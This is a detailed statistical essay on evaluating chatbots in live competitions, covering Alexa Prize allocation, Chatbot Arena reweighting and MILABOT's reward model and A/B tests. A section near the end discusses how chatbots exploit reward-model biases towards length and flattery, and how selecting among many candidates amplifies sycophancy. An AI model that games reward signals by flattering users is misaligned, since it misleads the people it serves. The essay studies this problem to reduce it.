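Nie and colleagues show that an option's average is never too high in expectation if the allocation rule meets two conditions. First, a better record must never reduce an option's chance of selection, other things being equal. Second, when the rule does not select an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it selects. Odds proportional to ratings appear to meet both conditions. The bias in the Alexa Prize was probably small, though, because a socialbot whose 3.0 average was 0.1 too high by luck would have gained only about 3% in traffic. The risk of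 a large bias is greater in a short contest, or in one that sends nearly everybody to the current leader.

A simple remedy is to estimate the averages from separate data, an approach Nie and colleagues compare with a more elaborate statistical correction. An organiser could assign a fifth of users at equal, fixed odds and score the competitors on those users alone, while assigning everyone else based on ratings. If fifteen socialbots together collected 3,000 ratings a day, the reserved fifth would give each of them 40 a day, or 1,840 over the 46 days of Amazon's semifinals. With the standard deviation of 1.52 stars mentioned earlier, each average would have a standard error of about 0.035. Amazon did something similar in two successive phases, basing the semifinal result on a period when ratings no longer affected how traffic was shared.

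### Outages

A socialbot that stops working can't take its share of users. Ram and colleagues describe how Amazon watched real conversations for signs of failure and also sent simulated ones to every socialbot. It removed socialbots that were not responding properly or that gave profane or offensive replies. A removed socialbot's team had to wait at least six hours before switching it back on, which left time to repair and test it.

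This protected users but could also change who rated each socialbot. A socialbot that loses six hours of traffic on a Saturday evening may miss a different group of people from one that loses six hours on a Tuesday morning. Overload is most likely when traffic is heaviest, such as just after a promotion, when many callers may be new to socialbots. A socialbot prone to overload would miss these newcomers, while its rivals would be rated by them. Sending it extra users the following week would restore its total number of users but not the mix, as in the example of the two weeks.

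An average rating also leaves out the hours when a socialbot was offline. One that was offline a quarter of the time could still have the highest rating, even though people using it at home would find the outages very frustrating. Organisers should compare socialbots over the hours when all of them were running, and publish the share of time each was available next to its rating.

### Expectations that users bring from other competitors

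Even if users are assigned perfectly at random and there are no outages, one competitor can still affect another's ratings. According to Ram and colleagues, some Alexa Prize teams gave their socialbots quizzes and voice games. MILABOT had none. Its developers thought that by mid-August 2017 many users had already met other socialbots and had come to expect such activities. Someone who had enjoyed a quiz with another socialbot might ask MILABOT for one, get a baffling reply and give it two stars. The developers inferred these expectations from the timing of their tests and did not measure how much they lowered MILABOT's scores.

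Statisticians call this interference. When users are equally likely to be sent to any socialbot, all the socialbots get users with broadly similar histories, so all of them get requests for games. These requests lower the ratings only of socialbots that can't respond to them, so MILABOT's rating depended partly on what other teams had built. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find the socialbot people most enjoy, since they evidently like games, but it is a problem if the aim is to measure how well socialbots converse.

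An organiser could estimate the effect from its own records. Amazon gave socialbots a disguised identifier for each user so that they could recognise returning users. Among users whose second conversation was with MILABOT, Amazon could have compared those whose first socialbot offered games to those whose first socialbot did not. The lottery chose each user's first socialbot at random, so the two groups would have started out alike. The comparison would be imperfect, because a good first socialbot may persuade more people, and different people, to return.

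Arena has found direct evidence of a different kind of carry-over. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies. They also favoured the model on the left. Arena estimates both effects when it fits its ranking model, to keep them out of the scores. The changelog does not explain the first effect, but visitors may have chosen that organisation's model because they already liked its style, or a similar voice may have made the conversation read more smoothly. Carry-over does not always appear, however. As mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues found that voters were no more likely to reject a pair of answers just after seeing a better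 model.

### How Arena chooses pairs

Chatbot Arena has to choose two models for each battle, and 50 models make 1,225 possible pairs. At first the organisers concentrated votes on models of similar strength, because the results of those battles were more uncertain. Chiang and colleagues then developed a rule based on how much precision the next vote would add. For each pair, let v be the estimated variance and n the number of votes so far. The odds of showing the pair are proportional to

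√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

which is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the pair's win rate. If two pairs have the same v, and one has 100 votes while the other has 400, the rule shows the first about eight times as often.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Estimating the pairs' win rates to a chosen precision took 6,800 votes with random choice and 4,400 with the new rule. Estimating the models' overall scores, which decide the ranking, took 17,200 votes with random choice and 16,400 with the rule, a difference of only 5%. The rule probably helps less with overall scores because the Bradley-Terry model uses a vote on one pair to inform the scores of other models as well. A site that mainly publishes overall scores therefore gains little precision by choosing pairs strategically.

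Arena's stated rules have since moved closer to equal odds. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty of that score. Like Amazon's early lottery, this gave visitors more conversations with the better systems. By April 2026, Arena said that public models typically had equal odds, with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading models. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience but no longer gives those examples. All three versions require at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80%.

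### What uneven sampling does to the scores

In all three policies, Arena also promises that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased, however it sets the odds. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts four times as much as a vote on a pair with a 4% chance. This makes the estimate of a pair's win rate unbiased even if earlier votes influenced the odds, as long as the odds are known and never zero.

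The promise in the policies is a little too broad. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a scheme that weights battles inversely to how frequently they appear. If the scheme uses the observed frequency rather than the odds at the time of the vote, the bias that Nie and colleagues describe could remain, though it should be tiny with thousands of votes. Weights also can't supply votes for two models that never met because one retired before the other arrived. Balancing the pairs doesn't correct for differences in when the votes were cast. For example, the battles that Arena creates from ordinary chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, and a model retired before March 2026 has no votes from them. Dates may matter less here than in a contest with star ratings, since voters' choices between unchanged models were stable in 2024.

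Reweighting also makes the scores less precise. Suppose a model has fought 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, and the two match-ups are weighted equally. If individual votes vary equally in both match-ups, the variance of the combined win rate is proportional to ¼ × (1/900 + 1/100), or 1/360. The model's 1,000 votes then give the same precision as 360 votes split evenly between the two opponents. When LMArena introduced its new weights in July 2025, it reported wider confidence intervals and expected more ties in the ranking as a result.

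### Traffic as training data

Extra battles can also help a developer build its next model. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now out of date, developers could ask for data containing their own models' answers. For an unreleased model, they received its rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes. A developer could therefore get up to 10,000 examples from a model with 50,000 votes, but only 1,000 from one with 5,000. Arena still shares conversations with these developers.

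A rule that favours leading models for the visitors' benefit can therefore also give leading developers more evidence of what voters like. Reweighting doesn't remove this advantage, because it changes how much each vote counts in the ranking but not how many conversations a developer receives. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in a passage that Willison quotes, describes an open-weight model that seemed to get notably fewer battles than proprietary ones. An organiser could vary the traffic without widening the gap in data by sharing the same number of conversations with every entrant, however many battles its models have had.

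## Learning from user ratings and deciding which features to leave out

An entrant that receives conversations and ratings from a live competition has to decide how its chatbot should learn from them and what information to exclude. MILABOT's developers documented both decisions in detail. They also designed most of the system's input features themselves, so a reader can work out fairly exactly what the system could learn from user ratings.

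### How MILABOT chose a reply

Whenever a user spoke, 22 separate programs, which Serban and colleagues call response models, could each propose a reply. Some filled in templates, like the 1960s therapist program Eliza. Others searched Reddit discussions, newspaper comments or film subtitles for a suitable reply. Still others passed the user's words to a search engine or composed a follow-up question word by word. In one example, after a user mentioned having two rabbits, the proposed replies included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", "bye doggie" and a fact about the names for male and female rabbits.

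If a response model returned a priority response, such as an answer to "What is your name?", MILABOT used it immediately. Otherwise a policy, a rule for choosing the next response, picked one of the candidates. The team's policies relied on a network that scored each candidate, and MILABOT normally chose the one with the highest score.

The network used 1,458 features computed from the conversation and the candidate reply. Many represented the meanings of words as lists of numbers. Others recorded which response model wrote the candidate, whether it repeated a word from the user's last message, or whether it contained a negation. The network passed these features through a layer of 500 units and another of 20, then produced five probabilities, one for each grade from "very poor" to "excellent". It had to finish within 150 milliseconds because the developers feared that slow replies would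 annoy users. That limit and a shortage of data ruled out larger networks that could have worked directly from the text.

### Lowering the crowdworkers' labels

The first training signal came from Mechanical Turk workers who had taken no part in the conversations. They read up to four utterances from a conversation between an Alexa user and an early version of MILABOT, then rated four candidate replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The team collected 199,678 of these labels, about 46 times the number of rated conversations it later used to predict user scores. Each label applied to a single reply, whereas a user's rating covered the whole conversation.

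The network learned to predict the probability of each grade. If those probabilities are p1 to p5, the candidate's score is p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5.

The developers read through the labels and found that workers often overrated generic replies, such as "I don't know" or "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" A worker who sees such a reply once may reasonably call it good, but a user will soon tire of hearing it every other turn. The team therefore lowered some labels before training. They changed every 5 to a 4 for four response models that mostly gave generic replies, and took one grade off any reply made up entirely of very common words. For a model that handled questions about films, they lowered any label above 2 to 2, because the model had a bug while the workers were rating it.

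The reason for lowering the labels is sound, but the size of the reduction was a guess. The rule is also crude, because it depends partly on which response model wrote the reply. Alicebot, one of the four models, also produced "What did you like about the robots in that movie?" in a conversation about Star Wars, and a 5 for that question would have become a 4. Workers could have penalised repetition themselves if they had been shown more of each conversation, though they would have had more to read.

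The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' labels that were held back for testing. About 8% of the replies it chose were "excellent", more than twice the share for any of three simple alternatives, but about 46% were "poor" or "very poor". The team seems to have lowered the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so this test can't show whether lowering them brought them closer to what users wanted.

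### Predicting the user's final score

A bystander's view of what is appropriate may differ from an Alexa user's view of what is enjoyable. The team therefore built a reward model to predict the user's final score from the conversation so far and one reply. It is a linear regression: it multiplies each of 23 features by a weight and adds up the results. Let R_d be the user's final score for conversation d, and let g(h, a) be the prediction for reply a after history h. Training looks for the weights that minimise

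Σ_d Σ_t (g(h_dt, a_dt) − R_d)²,

where t runs over the turns of the conversation. (The paper prints "arg max" in front of this sum, evidently a slip, since the text describes minimising it.)

Every reply in a conversation has the same target. If a user gives two stars because of a misunderstanding at the end, all the good replies before it count as two-star replies. As written, the sum also gives a conversation with 40 turns ten times the weight of one with four.

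The team trained on 3,255 of its 4,340 rated conversations and tested on the other 1,085. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, report over five thousand, collected between June 30 and July 24, 2017. To get more out of so little data, the team fitted five regressions to different parts of the training set and averaged their predictions.

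The model predicted the scores poorly. Its mean squared error on the test conversations was 0.96, only 3% lower than the 0.99 from always predicting the average score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The error from always predicting the average equals the variance of the scores, so 0.99 implies a standard deviation of about one star. The live ratings described earlier had a standard deviation of about 1.52, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison between 0.96 and 0.99 should still hold if the team calculated both in the same way.

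Serban and colleagues blame the small dataset and the many influences on a rating that the features miss. A single mistake can decide the score. Children may rate differently from adults, as may groups taking turns from people alone. Users also differ in mood and in whether they expect games. They also emphasise speech recognition, although the recogniser's confidence had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.09 with the user's score. Their better evidence comes from reading the logs, where most conversations contained several recognition errors and users who encountered a large number were clearly frustrated.

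### Nine features that could change the choice

A model that predicts scores a little better than chance might still help a chatbot choose between candidate replies if its predictions differ from one candidate to the next. However, most of the 23 features are the same for every candidate.

| Feature | Number of values | Can differ between candidates at one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the five crowdworker grades and of priority status | 6 | Yes |
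| Whether the reply contains only very common words | 1 | Yes |
| Words in the reply, and the square root of that number | 2 | Yes |
| Type of the user's last message (request, question, statement or profanity) | 4 | No |
| Sentiment of the user's last message | 3 | No |
| Whether the user's last message contains only very common words | 1 | No |
| Length of the user's last message, in two forms | 2 | No |
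| Whether the user's last message suggests confusion | 1 | No |
| Number of turns so far, in three forms | 3 | No |

The paper does not draw the consequence, but it follows from the form of the model. Write the prediction as g(h, a) = c + u·f(h) + v·k(h, a), where f holds the fourteen features that depend only on the conversation so far and k holds the nine that depend on the candidate. The difference between two candidates, a and b, is then

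g(h, a) − g(h, b) = v·(k(h, a) − k(h, b)).

The fourteen features cancel. They may raise or lower the prediction for every candidate together, but they can't change which one comes first. (The paper describes one of the two forms of the user's message length as the square root of the words in the response. That looks like a misprint, and if it is literally true, the feature merely duplicates one of the nine.)

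The nine features that depend on the candidate reply amount to fewer than nine independent ones. Priority responses skip the ranking, so the priority value is zero for every candidate the model compares. The five grade probabilities add up to one, so only four are independent, and both length features come from the same word count. The remaining feature is a yes-or-no flag. With this model, MILABOT could learn from user ratings how much weight to give the crowdworkers' grades and whether to favour longer or less generic replies, but not, for example, that users like talking about animals, unless the grades already reflected that. Some of the 0.19 correlation may also come from the other fourteen features. They may help the model recognise users who are already annoyed, for example, but that doesn't help it choose a reply.

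The team used the reward model in two policies. One adjusted the scoring network to reproduce the reward model's predictions. The other used REINFORCE, which makes recorded replies more likely in proportion to the reward they received. Its reward was the predicted score. A third policy used REINFORCE with the users' actual scores, divided by the number of turns. In both REINFORCE policies, the reward for a reply was zero if the user's next message was negative. A fourth policy learned from simulated conversations and took its rewards from the crowdworkers' grades instead of user ratings. In the live tests, neither policy that used the reward model scored higher than a simple rule for choosing between two response models.

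Later work on much larger samples also found that most of the usable information was in the users' behaviour. Fang studied 68,453 user-rated conversations with Sounding Board, the 2017 winner. Features of what users said and did predicted the scores with a rank correlation of 0.30, and adding features of the bot's language and content left it at 0.30. Kim and colleagues used software that estimated sentiment from users' voices and words, and reached a correlation of 0.24 on 6,308 conversations. The bot's replies still matter, since users are largely reacting to them. But a chatbot has to choose its reply before the user reacts, so a model that relies on reactions can predict scores quite well and still be a poor guide to choosing the next reply.

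Fang used such a model to analyze conversations after they had ended. He trained it on scores for whole conversations and then applied it to shorter stretches about a single topic. Crowdworkers compared 250 pairs of stretches, each pair from the same conversation, and said which the user had probably liked better. The model's scores correlated with their votes at 0.36, compared with 0.02 for the number of turns. The crowdworkers were guessing at users' feelings, so their votes are only indirect evidence of satisfaction. Even so, the scores helped identify faults that a developer could fix. The lowest-scoring way to start a topic was to pick a noun out of the user's last sentence. For example, if a user said the music in a film was good, the chatbot would offer to tell them something interesting about music.

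### Withholding speech-recognition confidence

Amazon's speech recogniser gave each transcript a confidence value, which estimated how likely the words were to be right. When this value fell below a threshold, MILABOT asked the user to repeat the sentence. The developers did not give the value to the scoring network or any of the response models, although they thought that using it could improve the system significantly.

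Serban and colleagues left out the speech recogniser's confidence value because their experiments compared policies by the scores that users gave. A policy with access to that value might learn to respond cautiously when the transcript was doubtful, and might win for that reason alone. The researchers regarded such a win as a product of an imperfect recogniser, and wanted to know which policy would satisfy users if recognition were perfect.

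They call recognition errors a confounding factor, but they also assigned users to policies at random, so each policy had the same share of noisy kitchens and poor microphones on average. The exclusion isn't needed to make the comparison fair in that respect. It mainly changes what the experiment measures. Suppose, for example, that speech is clear in 60% of conversations and that the other 40% contain many recognition errors.

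| Policy | Clear speech | Many errors | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.00 |
| B, without the confidence value | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| B, with the confidence value | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.08 |

B wins if the confidence value is included, and it is the better chatbot for the people who use the system today. Leaving the value out makes A the winner, and A does converse better when speech is clear. A research team that expects speech recognisers to improve has good reason to care more about clear speech, but someone choosing a chatbot for people's homes this year should prefer B.

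Withholding the value only roughly answers the research team's question. Misheard words still reach the scoring network as text, and a policy can cope with them by preferring replies that suit almost anything, such as "How does that make you feel?" The developers acknowledged that speech recognition errors remained a substantial problem in their experiments.

Policies can also cause speech recognition errors. An open question invites a long answer, which the recogniser is more likely to get wrong than a single expected word. Serban and colleagues mention a rival socialbot that began by asking users to choose between news, sports and politics, so that the recogniser had only to tell a few words apart. Errors caused by a policy differ between the groups, but they are part of the policy's effect on users. An analysis that removed them would overrate a policy whose questions led to answers the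 recogniser often got wrong.

The team planned a different remedy, which was to have Mechanical Turk workers type their conversations. Typing removes speech recognition errors and keeps the system from interrupting users. But the plan also replaces Alexa users with paid workers, and typed messages may be shorter or tidier than speech, so a different result could come from either change. A typed test is therefore most useful alongside a live one. If the same policy does best in both tests, recognition errors probably don't explain its success.

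Statistical adjustment keeps the real users but is easy to get wrong. The obvious method, comparing conversations with the same average confidence, is biased if policy A asks open questions and policy B does not. A's conversations will reach a high average mainly when the room is quiet and the speaker unusually clear, so A's easiest users would be compared with B's ordinary ones. Using confidence in the user's first words avoids this, because the policy has not yet said anything. An organiser could record it and publish separate averages for clear and unclear openings. One phrase is a crude measure of how noisy a room is, but the two averages would give researchers and buyers the figure each needs from the same conversations.

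An entrant that only wants to win has no reason to keep any of the recogniser's output from its bot. Sounding Board used the recogniser's alternative transcripts as well as its first choice. In Fang's example, the bot asks how the user's day is going, and the top transcript of the answer is "I'm five". A lower-ranked transcript contains "I'm fine", so the bot can reply "Glad to hear it!"

### Leaving out games and quizzes

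MILABOT's developers also left out games and quizzes. They present this as part of the system's achievement, because it earned its scores through conversation. The one exception was a program that told short stories. It ran only when a user asked for a story, and the rest of the system never suggested one.

Sounding Board had about 23,000 trivia questions and a personality quiz based on a psychological questionnaire. During the quiz, the bot gave its own answers, included some joke questions and ended by telling users which Disney character they resembled. The quiz interrupted the conversation, but the bot also used the results to choose later topics. The line between a quiz and ordinary conversation is hard to draw. MILABOT had a store of about 2,500 fun facts and might ask, "Did you know that male rabbits are called bucks?" If it had asked the user to guess the word first, that would have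 been a trivia question.

The case for excluding games is weaker than the case for withholding speech confidence. A better recogniser would remove recognition errors, but a user's enjoyment of a quiz is real whatever the technology. Games therefore distort a rating only if it is meant to measure conversational skill alone. Quizzes distort conversation length more seriously, because every question adds a turn whether or not the user is enjoying it.

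A team that gives up games while its rivals keep them handicaps itself without making the contest a purer test of conversation. An organiser who wants such a test should ban games for everyone and define what counts as a game before the contest starts. If games are allowed, the organiser can estimate how much they add to ratings by having each socialbot switch them off for a random share of its users. If a socialbot averages 3.4 stars with games and 3.1 without, games account for up to 0.3 stars. The true figure may be smaller, because some users will mark the socialbot down for lacking a quiz they met elsewhere.

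### Which features later reward models exploit

MILABOT's developers could keep a feature out of their model by deleting it from the list of inputs. Many reward models are now language models that take the full text of a reply as input, which always reflects the reply's length, tone and any flattery. To make such a model ignore length, a developer has to weaken the link between length and the training labels.

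Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compare two replies to the same conversation, and the reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where x is the conversation, y₁ the preferred reply and y₂ the other. Any part of r that depends only on x cancels, just as fourteen of MILABOT's features do. Here, though, it cancels during training, so the model gains nothing by learning to recognise cheerful users and has to learn what separates the replies. Before training, the team filters the pairs by criteria that include the difference in length and in the number of emojis. If both replies are about equally long, length can't explain much of the annotator's preference.

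Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as giving it a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. The team relied mainly on the annotators and used only two of the user signals, both to select training examples. MILABOT's developers had faced the same choice between plentiful judgments of single replies by outsiders and noisy reactions from real users. In Meta's tests on live users, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, meaning how widely and how deeply people used the characters. Engagement is only a proxy, however, since people can keep using a product that leaves them dissatisfied.

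Other researchers look for satisfaction in what users write next instead of asking for a rating. *WildReward* (2026) includes a scale for grading users' follow-up messages. A message counts as positive engagement only if it builds on the reply and shows clear positive emotion, as in "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" A plain "Okay, next question" counts as unclear, and the grader may then go by the quality of the reply. This method adds reactions from people who would never have left a rating, but it also favours replies that make people sound pleased, which a reply can do by praising the user.

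The choice of reward also matters in small experiments. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) compares three rewards for a robot that talks to people in public: the user's rating, whether the conversation reached a proper close, and whether it lasted at least two turns. In the analysis of user ratings, several estimated effects have standard errors above 1,000. Errors this large usually mean that some groups had almost no examples of one outcome, so the ratings were too few or too uniform to show what influenced them.

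Flattery and agreement, known as sycophancy, have become a major concern in research on reward models. Researchers define sycophancy in different ways, and the definition affects what a developer would remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) restricts it to endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also includes excessive emotional validation and uncertain claims presented as facts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has a language model rate from 0 to 10 how much a reply agrees with or flatters the user. On that scale, agreeing with a user who is right could earn a high score. Penalising high scores might therefore produce a chatbot that contradicts people for no reason, so it is safer to penalise agreement only where the user is known to be wrong.

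A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect when a system chooses from many candidate replies. Suppose, as an extreme case with invented numbers, that one candidate in ten flatters the user and the reward model always ranks flattering replies first. The user gets flattery 10% of the time with one candidate, but with N independent candidates the chance is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four candidates and 90% for 22, the number of response models in MILABOT. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also treats N as a measure of how hard the system is optimising for the reward.

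*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that measures against a single bias redirect the optimisation towards others. It cites a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, in which a detector trained to spot replies exploiting a reward model's bias towards length also worked for replies exploiting its bias towards sycophancy, and vice versa. Training a chatbot to exploit either bias also made it worse on the other. A longer reply may also contain more useful information, so removing the influence of length altogether would discard some of what users value. A developer who filters training pairs by length should therefore check whether the new reward model rewards flattery more than the old one did, and whether it still scores a full answer above a short one that leaves out something the user needs.

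## Comparing versions of one system in live A/B tests

A team that has trained several versions of its chatbot can choose which to enter by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to versions running at the same time. MILABOT's developers ran three A/B tests in July and August 2017. The policy that won the first test came second in the next and led by only 0.03 stars in the last, largely because the tests had too few ratings to distinguish policies of similar quality.

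### MILABOT's procedure

When Amazon randomly assigned a user to MILABOT, the team's own software then randomly picked the policy that would choose the replies. All the policies in a test ran at the same time, and the rest of the system stayed the same or almost the same. The team counted only each person's first rating and ignored conversations without a rating, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

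Scores from different tests are not comparable, because the users change from one period to the next. Serban and colleagues state this rule clearly but don't always follow it. For example, they write that both policies in the second test did better than the policies in the previous one. One policy took part in both tests, and its score rose from 2.86 to 3.06, so a later policy could score 0.2 stars more than an earlier one without being any better. The team had also made small changes to the opening questions and the profanity filter between the tests.

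### Six policies in the first test

The first test, from July 29 to August 6, compared five trained policies and one simple rule. About 200 users rated each. In the policies' names, "AMT" stands for Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the crowdworkers' grades came from. "Off-policy" means that a policy learned from conversations that a different version of the system had with users.

| Policy | How it chooses a reply | Average score, with 95% margin of error |
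|---|---|---|
| Evibot + Alicebot | Takes the answer from Evi, Amazon's question-answering service, if there is one, and otherwise Alicebot's template reply | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Supervised AMT | Picks the reply with the highest predicted crowdworker grade | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | Adjusts Supervised AMT to match the reward model's predictions of user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | Favours the kinds of reply that came before high user scores in recorded conversations | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
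| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Learns in the same way, but from predicted scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning AMT | Learns from simulated conversations which replies lead to good crowdworker grades over several turns | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

Q-learning came first with a clear lead. Supervised Learned Reward, the policy that imitated the reward model, came last, but only 0.12 stars behind the simple rule. The margins of error are far wider than that gap, so its last place is little evidence that it was worse.

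### How strong the evidence for Q-learning was

Serban and colleagues report that Q-learning scored significantly higher than every other policy at the 95% level. This means that the p-value for each comparison was below 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least as large if the two policies were equally good.

The full paper specifies one-tailed tests, a detail missing from the shorter paper by Serban and colleagues. A one-tailed test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed for the researchers' favourite policy. A two-tailed test also counts equally large leads for the other policy, which doubles the p-value. A one-tailed test is fair if the researchers chose their favourite before seeing the scores. MILABOT's developers had three favourites, Q-learning, REINFORCE and Supervised AMT, so two-tailed tests would have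 been more appropriate.

The papers do not report p-values, but the published averages and margins allow rough estimates. For Q-learning, the two-tailed values are about 0.056 against the simple rule, 0.050 against REINFORCE, 0.046 against REINFORCE Learned Reward, 0.018 against Supervised AMT and 0.006 against Supervised Learned Reward. Its leads over the simple rule and REINFORCE are therefore borderline.

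Making five comparisons also raises the odds of a significant result arising by chance. If all the policies were equally good and the five tests were independent, at least one would be significant 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower here, because all five comparisons use the same Q-learning score. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 5% to 1%. At that threshold, only Q-learning's lead over Supervised Learned Reward is significant with two-tailed tests. Its lead over Supervised AMT also just passes if the tests are one-tailed.

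This correction suits a researcher who wants to say which of the five policies Q-learning beat. It is too strict for the claim that Q-learning beat all five, because that claim requires all five tests to be significant, which would rarely happen if the six policies were equally good. A false winner is more likely if two policies are equally good and the other four are far behind. Uncorrected one-tailed tests would then declare one of the two the best about 10% of the time. The first test was therefore fairly good evidence that Q-learning was better than the weakest policies, but weak evidence that it was the best.

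### Two more tests of the leading policies

The team added a third test because the result of the second was surprising. This test compared only Q-learning and REINFORCE, so each had many more users.

| Dates in 2017 | Users per policy | Q-learning | REINFORCE | Q-learning's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 6 | About 200 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | +0.29 ± 0.29 |
| August 6 to 15 | About 600 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | −0.14 ± 0.17 |
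| August 15 to 21 | About 300 | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 | +0.03 ± 0.25 |

The papers do not report the figures in the last column. The margin for a difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so for the first test it is √(0.20² + 0.21²) = 0.29.

The papers give inconsistent numbers of users. For the second test, the full paper gives about 800 ratings in total but also about 600 users per policy, which can't both be right. Judging by the margins of error, 600 per policy is correct, and the shorter paper gives the same figure. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so if 200 users give a margin of 0.21, a margin of 0.12 takes about 200 × (0.21 / 0.12)² = 613 users. For the third test, the shorter paper gives about 300 ratings in total and the full paper about 300 per policy. The margins fit the full paper's figure.

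Neither of the later gaps was significant. The best single estimate comes from combining all three tests, giving each lead a weight of one divided by its squared margin, so that more precise tests count for more. The weights are 11.9, 34.7 and 16.3, which add up to 62.9, and the combined lead is

(11.9 × 0.29 − 34.7 × 0.14 + 16.3 × 0.03) / 62.9 = −0.01 stars,

with a margin of 1/√62.9 = 0.13. On this calculation, the two policies were about equally good, and it is unlikely that either was better by more than about 0.14 stars.

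Even this estimate may slightly favor Q-learning. The team had singled it out as the highest scorer of six in the first test, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Without that test, Q-learning's combined lead is −0.09 ± 0.14, which is too uncertain to show which policy was better. The full paper still concludes from the third test that Q-learning was better, citing its tiny lead in ratings, longer conversations, and more positive and fewer negative user messages. Only the difference in positive messages was anywhere near significant. With four measures to choose from, a team can usually find one that supports its preferred version, so it should decide before the test which measure it will use to pick the better version.

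The team also compared Q-learning's score of 3.15 with the semifinal average of 2.92 for all teams. The two figures come from different periods, and Q-learning scored 2.92 in the second test.

### Fewer children, higher expectations or chance

Serban and colleagues think that Q-learning lost its lead because the users changed. Q-learning took more risks than REINFORCE, often choosing a fact, a newspaper comment or a search result, while REINFORCE strongly preferred Alicebot's safer replies. Q-learning's replies were also more specific, with an average of 1.98 noun phrases compared with 1.45 for REINFORCE. A specific reply can start an interesting conversation, but it can also derail one. The developers thought that the later users expected more and were less tolerant of mistakes. In their view, this group included fewer children, because the summer holidays were ending, and more people who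 knew other socialbots.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores give it little support. If users had become harder to please, both policies should have scored lower, but REINFORCE rose by 0.20 stars while Q-learning fell by 0.23. Their average score was 3.01, 2.99 and 3.05 across the three tests. The team's small improvements might have hidden some extra harshness, but the ratings show no sign of it. The third test took place entirely in term time, so REINFORCE should have kept or extended its lead, but Q-learning was marginally ahead. The margin of error in that test is wide enough, though, that REINFORCE could truly have led by 0.14 stars.

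Chance can explain most of the pattern without any assumption about children. If Q-learning's true lead had been the same in all three tests, results at least this inconsistent would occur about 4% of the time. That calculation does not account for how the team selected Q-learning, and the selection makes a large first lead less surprising. The leads in the second and third tests differ by only 0.17 ± 0.30. Serban and colleagues themselves list insufficient statistical power among four possible reasons for the third result. The others are that users wanted to discuss topics that suited Q-learning, that many children were still using the system, and that people had tired of REINFORCE's bland replies.

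The developers could have tested their explanation within a single period, for example by sorting users by any hint of age in their first words, spoken before the policy had any influence. If the explanation was correct, Q-learning should have led among the likely children and trailed among the likely adults.

MILABOT's developers found some evidence about users' tastes in a second experiment on the same conversations. One of the system's programs picked its opening question at random from 40. With the two leading policies, ratings averaged 3.17 for conversations in which it asked about animals, food or films, and 2.91 for those in which it asked about news or politics. That difference is almost as large as Q-learning's lead in the first test. The developers had noticed many apparent children and teenagers in the transcripts, and thought the users' ages were a likely reason for the difference.

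The team seems to have grouped the questions by topic after seeing the scores. Not every comparison was fully random either, because the policy could choose a different reply unless the user began with a greeting. The design is still worth copying, because every user counts in both experiments if the software chooses the policy and the opening question by separate random draws.

### How many ratings a test needs

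The number of ratings needed depends on how much individual ratings vary. Venkatesh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 stars across all the socialbots in the competition. MILABOT's margins imply almost the same figure, since 0.21 / 1.96 × √200 = 1.52.

Let σ be the standard deviation and δ the smallest gap the team wants to be able to detect. A two-tailed test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, known as 80% power, if each version gets

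n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

rated conversations. In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1.5, a gap of 0.3 stars takes about 390 ratings per version and a gap of 0.1 takes about 3,500. Since δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings.

MILABOT's second test collected roughly 1,200 usable ratings in nine days, or about 130 a day. At that rate, detecting a gap of 0.1 stars between two policies would have taken almost eight weeks, longer than the semifinals lasted. Comparing six policies at once would have tripled that time. Correcting for five comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 1% and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58, so detecting a gap of 0.3 stars takes about 580 ratings per version instead of 390.

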